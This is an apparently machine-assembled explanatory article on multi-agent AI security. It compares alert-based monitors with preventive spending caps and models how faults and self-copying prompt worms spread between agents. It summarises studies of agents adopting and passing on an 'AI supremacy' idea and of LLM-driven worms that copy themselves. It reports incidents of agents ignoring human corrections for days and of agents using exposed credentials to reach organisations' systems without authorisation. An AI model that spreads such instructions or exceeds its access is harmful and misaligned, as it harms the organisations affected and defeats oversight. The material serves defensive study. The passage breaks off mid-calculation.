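# Detection and prevention in multi-agent security: why an alert may come too late to stop a cascade

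## Agents, cascades and the difference between detecting and preventing

Multi-agent security deals with what happens when one of several AI agents working together goes wrong or falls under hostile control. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, planning a step, using tools to carry it out and observing the result. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that affect one another through messages, delegated tasks or shared files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, counts anything through which one agent can affect another as a link, including a file that both can edit.

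A cascade is a fault or hostile instruction that does more harm as it spreads from one agent to others. Organisations have two broad kinds of defence against it. A detective control recognises and reports misuse but does not itself stop the action. A preventive control makes an action impossible, or limits it, before it takes effect. The central question is how far good detection can replace prevention when agents act faster than the people who supervise them.

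### A purchasing system with a false record

A hypothetical company buys its office supplies through three agents. A planner decides what to order, a search agent finds a supplier and writes its details into a shared file, and a payment agent pays the supplier. One morning, the search agent adds a supplier that does not exist, with details of a working bank account. Somebody may have planted the record, or the model may have mixed up two web pages. The planner orders goods for €400, and the payment agent pays at 9:00. When no confirmation arrives, the planner treats the order as failed and places it again, and the payment agent pays again at 9:02. The loop that normally lets an agent recover from a failed step now produces a payment every two minutes.

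None of the agents has broken a rule, because the payment agent may pay any supplier in the file and the false supplier is in it. *Airlock* (2026), a proposal for containing faults in multi-agent systems, describes how one agent's faulty output spreads across tasks and machines without any downstream agent exceeding its permissions. The fault spreads further if a second department, with its own planner and payment agent, reads the same file. When that planner picks the false supplier at 9:30 and starts ordering too, money goes out twice as fast.

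The evidence that Reid and colleagues collect suggests that adding agents is not a reliable way to catch errors. They cite a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

They also describe a real case with no attacker. In mid-2025, in a public experiment called the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 told another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching. Humans repeatedly told them that there was no list, but the search continued until a person stepped in to end it. Although the only harm was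 wasted time, the case shows that people can detect an error and tell the agents about it without stopping the cascade.

### What each control does to the same payment

The purchasing company could add a monitor that reads the payment log and sends an alert once a new supplier has received ten payments within an hour. The tenth payment leaves at 9:18 and the alert goes out at 9:19. Someone in finance reads it, checks whether the supplier is real and finds a colleague who can revoke the payment agents' access, which takes until 9:59. By then the first department has paid 30 times and the second 15 times, for a total of €18,000. The monitor worked correctly, but €14,000 of that total left after the alert.

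The company could replace the monitor with a rule in the payment gateway that no new supplier may receive more than €2,000 a day from the company as a whole. Five payments would go through, and the gateway would refuse the sixth at 9:10. The day's loss would stay at €2,000 even though nobody had noticed anything. Such a rule is a cap, a preventive limit that someone sets in advance and that software outside the agent enforces, whether or not anyone has recognised misuse. There are several types of cap, and all of them apply to honest and dishonest actions alike.

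Because the cap applies whether or not an order is honest, the gateway would also refuse an honest order of €2,400 from a new supplier. Refusing a payment also leaves the false record in the file, where it can cost the company another €2,000 the next day. The invented figures also favour the cap. A monitor that automatically froze payments after the third transfer would have limited the loss to €1,200, less than the cap allowed. The example shows that the loss under a monitor depends on how long the stop takes, while the loss under the cap does not, but it does not show that caps work better than monitors.

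### Inline checks, log review and an older vocabulary

A monitor that reads a log works on actions that have already happened, while an inline check must approve an action before it takes effect. Network security has long made a closely related distinction between intrusion detection systems (IDS) and intrusion prevention systems (IPS). The usual reference is the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), written by Karen Scarfone and Peter Mell for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An IDS automatically monitors events in a computer system or network and analyses them for signs of a possible incident. An IPS can do all of that and can also try to stop the incident, for instance by ending a connection or blocking an account. The guide is old, and NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finalising it, but the distinction applies fairly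 well to agents. It also applies when there is no attacker. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), NIST's short summary of the guide, gives the example of a user who enters the wrong address and accidentally tries to connect to another system.

A sensor's position largely determines what it can do. Scarfone and Mell distinguish an inline sensor, which traffic must pass through, from a passive sensor, which monitors a copy of the traffic. A passive sensor typically has no reliable way to keep the original traffic from reaching its destination. It can try to disrupt a connection, but they consider this generally less effective than inline methods. The company's log monitor is passive because it receives an accurate record of each payment, but the payments don't pass through it.

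Load and false alarms are two reasons to detect intrusions without blocking them. An inline sensor that cannot keep up delays or drops legitimate traffic, while a passive sensor that cannot keep up misses some incidents. Van Oorschot's textbook chapter *Intrusion Detection and Network-Based Attacks* (2019) illustrates the false alarm problem with a medical test that catches 98% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy. If one person in 100,000 has the disease, testing 100,000 people yields about 1,000 false alarms and one true one. When intrusions are this rare, the share of alarms that are genuine is roughly the rate of intrusions divided by the false positive rate, which can be tiny even for a test that sounds accurate. Automatically blocking every action that triggered such an alarm would stop about a thousand legitimate actions for each harmful one. Administrators can usually switch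 off the prevention features of an IPS and use it as an IDS.

The word "prevention" in IPS can mislead. An IPS acts in response to threats it has detected and lets through those it fails to recognise. Van Oorschot describes even a true IPS, which responds automatically in real time, as able to mitigate a subset of known attacks. An inline check may therefore depend on recognition as much as a log monitor does, although it has the chance to act earlier.

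*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check of this sort for agents, which examines each message before the receiving agent acts on it. The system feeds the message into a simplified model of the agent network and estimates how it would change the state of each agent and of the whole network. A second component, trained only on harmless runs, tries to reconstruct those states. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold derived from the harmless runs, the system blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it. The paper reports that attacks succeed less often against this system than against defences that isolate agents afterwards. The check is inline but is not a cap, so a message about the false supplier could pass if it resembled every other supplier message.

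To motivate the design, they ran a small pilot test in which they attacked one agent in a network of six and compared the run with a normal one. No single agent's state deviated by more than 3%, while the combined state deviated by about 52%. If this holds more widely, a monitor that checks agents one at a time will detect little of such an attack. But this was one pilot on one small network, and some of the gap may come from how the researchers combine the states or when they measure them, because a plain list of the six states could not deviate proportionally more than the agent that deviated most.

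### Two senses of prevention

"Prevention" covers two aims, and writers on agents do not always say which they mean. One is to stop the first compromise, so that the false supplier never gets into the file. The other is to limit the loss after a compromise, so that the false supplier collects €2,000 instead of €18,000.

*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes prevention as the phase that shrinks the attack surface and stops malicious actions before they execute, with tools such as code analysis and the isolation of untrusted files. It treats detection and reaction as separate phases. Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction between prevention controls, which act before a failure, and recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. They class structured forms for passing information between agents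 as prevention. They class caps on the number of sub-agents and on the rate of calls to other software as recovery, because these limit the damage if sub-agents keep running after the agent in charge of them has stopped.

Reid and colleagues classify a control by its relation to the failure as a whole, so on their scheme a cap is not prevention. The apparent conflict with the definition above is mostly a difference in what is being counted. One can also classify a control by its relation to a single action, and a spending limit is then clearly preventive, since the sixth payment never happens. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, does not use the word "prevention" and instead classifies defences by whether they can intervene before, during or after execution.

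The argument for caps applies only to the second aim. It assumes that a false record is already in the file, so showing that false records will always get in does not refute it. Even a cap that holds perfectly does not make the next compromise less likely.

### The argument in premises

The argument appears in several of these works, usually in part and in passing, and can't be credited to any one author. The combined argument is as follows.

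1. An alert removes no ability to act. A compromised agent has the same credentials and tools after the alert as before it.
2. Harm continues until a stop takes effect.
3. In the meantime the cascade grows, because each agent that the fault reaches may pass it on.
4. A cap is already in force when the first harmful act occurs.

Unlike an alert alone, a suitable cap limits the loss when a cascade does much of its damage before anyone can stop it.

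The first premise is nearly true by definition. Scarfone and Mell describe an alert as a notification, such as an e-mail or a page, that typically carries only basic information, so the administrator has to open the system to learn more. An organisation can connect the alert to an automatic halt, but then the halt is what removes the ability to act, and its speed and reliability matter. The second premise has exceptions because some faults stop on their own. For example, the planner might give up after twenty failed orders. The third is an empirical claim that will be true of only some systems. The fourth holds by construction if the agent cannot change or bypass the limit.

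One can accept these premises without concluding that caps are needed. Shi and colleagues make much the same complaint, that defences which isolate an agent after it has acted may come too late, but conclude that recognition should happen earlier. Earlier recognition is a reasonable solution where harmful messages look different from harmless ones, but a cap is justified where they look alike or where nobody can say in advance whether they will differ.

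Three assumptions carry the practical weight, and each needs testing for the system at hand.

For an alert to come too late, the cascade must be faster than the response. Reid and colleagues write that a failure can cascade through agents faster than a human can intervene, but they offer this as a general observation, not a measurement. In their interviews with industry in 2026, they also found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, with coding tools the main exception. In some of the tightly controlled customer-facing systems they describe, often only one agent is active at a time. If the purchasing company paid its suppliers once a week, a person with a log would have days to find the false one.

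The harm has to be hard to reverse. In the clearest example, from Shi and colleagues, an agent has leaked sensitive data, and identifying that agent does not bring the data back. *SoK* makes the milder point that blocking a message early may prevent a change that is difficult to undo later. Other harm is easy to undo. The company can restore yesterday's supplier file in a minute, and if the bank can recall every transfer made that morning, the difference between €2,000 and €18,000 is only some extra paperwork.

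Finally, the limit has to cover the harmful action. *SoK* warns that filtering one message is not enough if another route leads to the same effect, and limits have the same weakness. The gateway's limit applies to each new supplier separately, so ten false suppliers could together collect €20,000 in a day without breaching it, which is more than the company lost with the monitor. The limit also wouldn't apply if the false record led the search agent to send the company's customer list to a stranger, because no payment would occur.

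## How fast harm spreads from one agent to many

The false record in the purchasing company reached only two departments, so the loss could not keep accelerating. But if each compromised agent can compromise several others, the number of agents doing harm grows exponentially at first. A simple model of this growth from epidemiology applies fairly well to agents.

### The branching model

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. If R is 3, the first agent compromises three others, those three compromise nine, and in general generation n adds Rⁿ agents. The expected total after n generations is

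1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ = (Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / (R − 1).

If each compromised agent compromises three others (R = 3), the total after ten generations, including the first agent, is (3¹¹ − 1) / 2 = 88,573 compromised agents. About two thirds of them are in the last generation.

If each compromised agent compromises R others on average and R is below 1, each generation is expected to be smaller than the one before, and the expected total never exceeds 1/(1 − R). That limit is 5 agents, including the first, when R is 0.8, and 20 when R is 0.95, so a cascade that is bound to die out can still do a good deal of harm first.

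*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies an epidemic model to agents and has the same threshold of R = 1. Below it, the expected size of a cascade is finite. Above it, a very large cascade is possible but not certain, because R is an average and the first few agents may happen to compromise nobody. If the number of agents that each one compromises follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events, about 6% of cascades die out when R = 3 and about 42% when R = 1.5.

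To turn generations into hours, one needs the generation time, g, which is the average time between an agent's compromise and its compromise of the next. After a time t, t/g generations have passed and the newest one contains R^(t/g) agents. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

d = g × ln 2 / ln R.

With R = 2, the cascade doubles once per generation. With R = 3 it doubles every 0.63 generations, and with R = 1.1 every 7.3 generations. The doubling time is proportional to the generation time g, but inversely proportional to the logarithm of R. Halving g therefore halves the doubling time, while an attacker starting from R = 3 would have to raise R to 9 to get the same effect. Near the threshold of R = 1, however, even a small cut in R, for instance by limiting contacts, slows the cascade a great deal.

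The growth can't continue for long in a finite population, because more and more contacts reach agents that are already compromised. The effective reproduction number is roughly R times the share of agents that are still clean. With R = 3, once two thirds of the population is compromised, each compromised agent compromises only one more on average, and after that each generation is smaller than the last. The table compares the formula with a population of 1,000 agents that pick their contacts at random and pass the fault on for one generation only.

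| Generations after the first agent | Total, unlimited population (R = 3) | Total, 1,000 agents (R = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 121 | 111 |
| 6 | 1,093 | 574 |
| 8 | 9,841 | 915 |
| 10 | 88,573 | 940 |

About 60 agents escape because the cascade runs out of new carriers. They would probably not escape if compromised agents stayed compromised and kept trying to compromise others.

### What sets R and g in agent systems

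R is roughly the number of contacts multiplied by the chance that the receiver accepts the message. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between agents, calculates R for agents with five contacts per interaction cycle. The most compliant model in the study accepted 84% of attempts, which gives an R of 5 × 0.84 = 4.2. The most cautious accepted 40%, which gives 2.0.

These are new compromises per cycle, although the paper's graphs label them as reproduction numbers. The projection assumes that people or automatic tools clean up 5% of the compromised agents in each cycle, so an agent stays compromised for about 20 cycles. In that time it would compromise about 84 or 40 others (its lifetime R) if the population were large enough to supply new contacts. This is why the projected cascade levels off at about 95% of the population even with the cautious model. So R depends on how long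 an agent stays compromised as well as on how persuasive it is. The curve is a projection that assumes every agent has the same number of contacts, and nobody observed a population of agents behaving this way.

Besides messages, *Collective Loss of Control* counts shared networks and stored files as contact, provided that agents use them. A single compromised agent that never sends a message can still have fifty contacts through a file that fifty agents read.

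The chance of acceptance varies widely between models. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that agents adopt and pass on, using teams of six coding agents that ran for 30 turns each. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, while those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread more readily than the harmful ideas. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost completely immune, which corresponds to an R close to zero. The warning was specifically about self-propagating ideas, and it would not obviously help against an ordinary-looking false supplier.

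An average acceptance rate can also mislead when agents share a base model. A rate of 40% might mean that every agent accepts four messages in ten, or that 40% of the agents run one model that accepts everything while the rest accept nothing. In the second case, the cascade stops at 40% of a mixed population but spreads to every agent in an organisation that uses only the vulnerable model. *Collective Loss of Control* similarly notes that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster, and treats its assumption of independent failures as a baseline.

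The generation time depends on how long a turn takes and on what prompts the next agent to act. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for detecting cascades, distinguishes abrupt cascades, which couple the whole system within a single turn, from gradual ones, which build up over many turns through memory and reused files. If R is 2 and agents answer one another every 30 seconds, the newest generation passes 1,000 agents after about five minutes. If they exchange files only once per working day, the same growth takes two weeks.

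### How one false statement spreads through a team

The most detailed measurements of a cascade among cooperating agents come from Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*. They followed a single false statement as agents read and reused one another's output. In their model, sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the statement in round t, and the next round follows from

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))],

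where the product runs over all agents j whose output agent i reads. Here β is the chance that one affected output leads the reader to adopt the error, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error again in a given round. The first term covers agents that keep the error. The square bracket is the chance that at least one source passes it on, and the factor in front of it makes the growth level off as fewer clean agents remain.

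While the error is still rare, it grows if βρ(A) > δ. The spectral radius of the network, ρ(A), measures how strongly the agents' connections feed back into one another. It is 5 in a team of six where everyone reads everyone else. The ratio βρ(A)/δ corresponds to R, since βρ(A) is the number of new adoptions per round and 1/δ is the average number of rounds an error lasts.

When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to observed runs, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and δ from 0 to 0.025, so an agent that had adopted the error almost never dropped it. Because the ratio becomes unstable when δ is this close to zero, they recommend the inequality instead, as a heuristic rather than a calibrated forecast. However, a strictly one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero and therefore never satisfies the inequality, even though an error can still travel down the chain to the last agent.

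The main experiment used six common frameworks, software kits for building teams of agents. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange the agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI arrange them around a central coordinator, and AutoGen and CAMEL put them in a group where each agent's messages go to the others. The first agent's instructions contained a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance role. The notice reached high coverage by the second message step in LangGraph and within three steps in AutoGen and CAMEL.

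In teams this small, there is barely an exponential phase, because an error can reach every agent in two or three generations. Where the error started mattered more. An error that started with the central coordinator reached every agent in both LangGraph and CrewAI. One that started with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of the agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because it could spread further only if the coordinator adopted it. A false statement presented as a bare claim rarely spoiled the team's final result, but versions that fitted the workflow better did so in most runs outside CrewAI.

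Xie and colleagues then added an inline check that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has confirmed. It blocks any contradiction and sends it back to the agent that wrote it. The final result stayed free of the error in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how thoroughly the check examined uncertain claims, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own output. These are averages over several frameworks and attacks. In one LangGraph setting, the fastest mode kept only 58.3% of results free of the error. Successful runs took an average of 150 to 218 seconds with the check, compared with 92 seconds with self-review.

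In one variant, with checking left on but blocking switched off, 3.1% of results stayed clean, hardly more than the 2.2% with no defence. This is a harsh test of detection, because no person was ready to act on what the check found. But these runs lasted about 86 seconds on average, so a person would have had to respond to an alert very quickly.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A false statement spreads because agents reuse one another's work. An attacker can also write an instruction that makes each agent pass it on, and researchers built the first examples in 2024. TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* describes Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ben Nassi and Ron Bitton named after the internet worm of 1988 and tested on AI email assistants. *Agent Smith*, from the same year, simulated spread among up to a million agents. *Prompt Infection*, by Lee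 and Tiwari, demonstrated spread between agents that message each other directly. Several studies from 2026 examine what stops such instructions from spreading.

In the teams that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, the first agent's idea often spread when that agent could reach all five others. When it could reach only one, which then had to persuade the rest, few agents adopted the idea, and most attempts failed at the second step. The researchers conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, because the ideas they bred were brittle, easy to defend against and fairly resource-intensive to produce. They expect larger and more capable systems to test some of those protections.

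*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines personal assistants that have no direct connection to one another. Each works for one user and keeps a private memory, and information moves between them only when users exchange documents. The main data set has 36 invented workplaces and private settings with 3 to 12 assistants each, followed over 10 to 20 time steps. The average number of documents an assistant received from others ranged from 1.2 in the least active settings to 4.6 in the most active. In larger simulations, assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna passed a hostile instruction to 60% to 80% of the population, in chains of up to eight hops.

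That result depends on the assistants being able to send documents to an outside server, which an organisation can prevent with strict limits on outgoing traffic. Without the server, the assistants had to reproduce the instruction from memory, and they lost part of it each time they summarised or paraphrased it. R then falls with each generation, so the formula with a constant R overstates the spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also mentions an experiment by Wu and colleagues with social media posts, in which the instruction never made a second hop.

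In this scenario, an assistant acts only when its user asks for something, so how quickly harm passes from one assistant to the next depends on office routine. Such a cascade would probably take days or weeks. It would also be hard to see, since every step is an ordinary request to read or write a document.

### Worms that carry or use a language model

A computer worm spreads to machines that have a weakness it can exploit. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm that uses a language model to work out its approach to each machine. They ran it 15 times for seven days on an isolated network of 33 machines. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, and its longest chains of copies averaged 5.1 generations.

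Spread to about 20 machines over five generations implies an R of about 1.5. Five generations in seven days implies a generation time, g, of at most about 33 hours and a doubling time of up to 56 hours. These estimates are crude because they ignore that spread levels off in such a small network.

The network was also deliberately vulnerable, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. The paper adds that segmenting a network, revoking credentials, and isolating and patching machines still interrupt the spread. But Guan and colleagues left out improvements whose only effect would have been to make the worm harder to detect.

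Anthropic published related experiments on 12 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the company set up eight simulated Android devices and placed an agent on one of them. With the large open model GLM-5.2 in charge, the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open model that Anthropic tested completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2. The devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. The trials therefore tested whether a large model can carry out the copying and did not show small devices infecting one another unaided.

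The speeds Anthropic estimates are low. On cheap television boxes, setting up the software to run a model on a new host would take 28 to 51 hours with one small model and 71 to 150 hours with another. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that infections would likely double over days. By comparison, conventional malware can act within seconds of arriving, and a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

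Even a worm that doubles slowly can infect many devices, because the infected devices share the work of spreading it. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years even at the fastest rate, and treats this as a reason for calm. If each new host started on another as soon as it was ready, however, 21 doublings of 28 hours would cover two million devices in under four weeks. The worm would spread much more slowly than that, since Anthropic needed 15 boxes to run the larger of the two models at all, but it would still take well under 6,300 years.

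The experiments also suggest that R can rise during a cascade. In one of Anthropic's tests, copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts raised their success rate from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. R can also rise when new models are released. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a study in which Anthropic's frontier models went from completing 6% of self-replication attempts to 81% within 12 months, and OpenAI's from none to 33%. Because R can change this quickly, organisations should not rely on a safe value measured last year.

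ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers call their estimate of speed and reach rough because it rests on one type of device and one past network of hijacked devices. The article also reports that Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois found the results unsurprising but noted that nobody had verified them independently.

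### Slow cascades and spread outside the laboratory

All of these measurements come from simulations or isolated test systems. The AI Village, where agents spent four days searching for an invented contact list, is a better guide to a cascade in a running system. Unlike in those tests, the number of agents involved hardly grew, because there were only a few to begin with. The harm came from the time four agents spent searching, up to 16 agent-days in total.

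Total harm depends on how many agents are affected, how long each stays affected and how much harm each does per hour. The number of agents matters most in a fast cascade, whereas duration mattered most in the AI Village. Human corrections did not take hold there, which is consistent with the very low values of δ that Xie and colleagues found. They also showed that correction takes more work when it is delayed. The team had produced one round of contaminated work when they intervened at the second message step, and almost four when they intervened at the sixth.

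There is little evidence from other deployed systems, and most of it doesn't concern spread between agents. In an October 2026 opinion piece in The New Indian Express, B. Ravindran and Jayat Joshi discuss the worm experiments alongside real incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They also discuss an advisory from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, about AI models that reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing by using credentials the organisations had left exposed. Nothing in the account suggests that one agent compromised the next, so these cases show that agents can cause harm outside a laboratory but provide no estimate of R. In every case the AI companies disclosed the intrusion after reviewing their own records, and none of the affected organisations seems to have noticed it.

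## How long detection takes, from the first harmful act to an effective stop

The time to stop a cascade, L, runs from the first harmful act to an effective halt. It is the sum of the detection delay, D, which ends with the alert, and the response delay, S, which runs from the alert to the halt. A detector's reported speed may cover only a small part of D.

### From the first false payment to the last

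In the purchasing company, the first false payment went out at 9:00 and the last ones at 9:58, a minute before someone revoked the payment agents' access. The table gives plausible times for the steps in between.

| Step | What happens | Complete at |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The gateway writes the first payment to its log | 9:00 |
| Collection | The monitor fetches the new log entry | 9:01 |
| Scoring | The monitor counts payments to the new supplier until it reaches ten | 9:19 |
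| Alert | The monitor sends an e-mail to the finance department | 9:19 |
| Triage | An employee opens the e-mail at 9:30 and checks whether the supplier exists | 9:45 |
| Decision | The employee concludes that the payments have to stop | 9:48 |
| Halt and withdrawal of credentials | A colleague with the right permissions revokes the agents' access | 9:59 |

D is 19 minutes here and S is 40. For most of that time, no software is working on the problem. The monitor waits 18 minutes for a tenth payment, the e-mail sits unread for 11, and it takes another 11 to find the right colleague and revoke the access. The calculation only adds one to a counter, which takes well under a millisecond. A monitor that calculated a thousand times faster would stop the payments at the same minute, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise this one as "millisecond detection".

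The last two steps coincide in this example because the payments stop when the agents lose their access. In other systems, an operator can shut down an agent but leave its passwords and keys valid, so a restarted agent, or anyone else with a copy, can carry on. *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* (Aryan, 2026) reports evidence of this from India's CERT-In. In the cases that AI companies disclosed to CERT-In, agents reused the same exposed credential in separate operations. In a separate criminal campaign, the attackers returned at greater scale to organisations that had only partly fixed the problem. L should therefore run until the access is gone, even if the agent that raised the alarm stopped earlier.

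### Why a detector cannot be both instant and quiet

The company's monitor could send its alert after one payment instead of ten, but then it would also send an alert for every honest new supplier. Statisticians study this trade-off as quickest change detection. They assume that observations follow one probability distribution under normal conditions and another after some unknown moment, and they try to detect the change as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms.

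The standard method is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain in a survey of the field. The test gives each observation x a score,

ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)),

where f₀(x) is the probability of that observation before the change and f₁(x) its probability afterwards. The score is positive if the observation is more typical of the changed state. The test adds up the scores in a running total that cannot fall below zero,

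Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)),

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose 10% of the company's payments normally lack an order confirmation, and the share rises to 50% once a false supplier is in the file. A payment without a confirmation then scores ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, and one with a confirmation scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. Before the change, the average score is −0.37, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the change, the average score is 0.51, so the total climbs. This second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, I, which measures how much information each observation provides about the change.

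The threshold sets the balance between fast detection and few false alarms. In a simulated run in the survey, a very small change occurred at observation 500, and a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, laid the foundation for calculating how good any such test can be. Let γ be the mean number of observations between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) gives his result in these terms: as γ becomes large, the best possible worst-case delay approaches

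ln(γ) / I.

"Worst-case" here means the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment and follows the least favourable observations. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives an intuitive explanation in which each observation after the change supplies I units of evidence on average, and a test that raises a false alarm only once in γ observations must collect about ln(γ) units before it stops.

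With γ = 10,000 and I = 0.5 (roughly its value in the payment example), the delay is 9.21/0.5, or about 18 observations. That is about 36 minutes if the company makes a payment every two minutes, and 18 seconds if an agent acts once a second. The next table shows how the delay varies.

| Mean observations between false alarms (γ) | I = 2 | I = 0.5 | I = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 9 | 92 |
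| 10,000 | 5 | 18 | 184 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 28 | 276 |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds about nine observations when I is 0.5. It adds many more if harmful actions resemble honest ones, because I is then small and the delay is inversely proportional to it. Where the signal is very clear, detection can be almost immediate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies the bound to the point at which a language model starts to make things up. With about 3.5 units of information per token (a word or part of a word) and one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens.

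Averaging over the observations before the change gives a less pessimistic measure of delay than taking the worst case, but it leads to the same formula, as the survey by Xie and colleagues explains. A compromised agent's behaviour may also not be known in advance. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes a version of CUSUM that estimates the unknown feature of the changed state as it goes along. For large γ, it achieves essentially the same delay, provided that the change belongs to a specified family of distributions.

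The basic formula assumes independent observations and a stable normal state, which is more of a problem for agents. An honest agent's behaviour changes whenever it gets a new task or model, so a detector tuned to last month's behaviour may flag the change as an attack.

The formula also depends on the harm continuing long enough to supply the observations. If one action leaks a customer list, there may be no second harmful action to observe. For a given rate of false alarms, the Shewhart chart, which scores each observation alone, is the test most likely to catch a change on its first observation. An inline check that looks at each payment separately works the same way. In the payment example, it could block every payment that lacks a confirmation, but it would then block 10% of payments in normal operation.

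### CASPIAN, a detector built for cascades

CASPIAN (Venkatesh and colleagues, May 2026) estimates after each turn how strongly each agent influences every other agent through messages, shared memory, tools and runtime behaviour such as delays and errors. It counts one agent as influencing another if the first agent's activity helps predict what the second does now, beyond what the second's own history predicts.

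These estimates form a matrix, and CASPIAN tracks its two largest singular values, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence within the team. It enters a warning state when the larger value and the sum of the two both grow while the relative gap between them narrows. Venkatesh and colleagues take this as a sign that separate streams of influence have begun to reinforce each other. They expect the gap to stay wide when the team is merely busy with ordinary work.

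CASPIAN can confirm an abrupt cascade in the same turn, but only if the pattern of influence shifts suddenly or spreads over several channels, and if the network contains a strong enough path for the cascade to travel along. Otherwise, CASPIAN observes a window of about 1/g turns, where g is the relative gap, and the warning has to hold for at least half of them. With a gap of 0.25, the window is four turns. A narrower gap is a sign of a cascade, but it also lengthens the window, so a gradual cascade with tightly coupled agents may take longer to confirm.

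The test covered 727 scenarios in each of four frameworks, or 2,908 runs. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of harmless runs, CASPIAN detected 79.0% of the attacks and raised an alert within five turns in 74.3% of them. In the AutoGen framework, it raised an alert that early in 79.2% of attacks, compared with 52.1% for the best competing method. The results for the LLM Debate framework are inconsistent, because the comparison with other methods gives a detection rate of 84.2%, but no type of attack in the detailed breakdown exceeds 76.1%.

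Among the cascades that CASPIAN detected, confirmation came an average of 1.5 to 2.7 turns after onset, depending on the framework and benchmark. A turn during a successful attack took about 19 seconds on one benchmark and 30 on the other, so the lag was roughly 30 to 80 seconds. CASPIAN adds 84 to 287 milliseconds of running time per turn, an increase of less than 1%. Venkatesh and colleagues correctly call this overhead, and the detection delay is several hundred times longer.

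The experiments also show a trade-off between speed and accuracy. When the researchers replaced the adaptive window with a fixed one, lengthening it from three turns to ten raised the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate from 74.1% to 77.3%. But it also lowered the share of attacks caught within five turns from 72.1% to 65.4%.

The researchers calculated the detection rate at 5% false positives by taking the strongest evidence from each complete run and setting a threshold afterwards. The early-detection figure comes from the live alert, which uses a separate rule, and they don't report how often that rule raises an alert on harmless runs.

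CASPIAN's measurements also end with the alert, so they provide an estimate of D but not of S. CASPIAN tries to identify the agent where the cascade began, and was right in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the benchmark and framework. This could help someone decide which agent to isolate. Venkatesh and colleagues write that CASPIAN enables timely intervention, but they did not halt an agent or withdraw a credential in any experiment.

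### A thousand false alerts for ten real ones

Attacks made up about three quarters of the scenarios in the CASPIAN test. They are presumably far rarer in a working system, so the same false-positive rate would make a larger share of alerts false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed how severe this effect is in computer security.

Take a company whose agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its monitor recognises 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

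- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alerts, and
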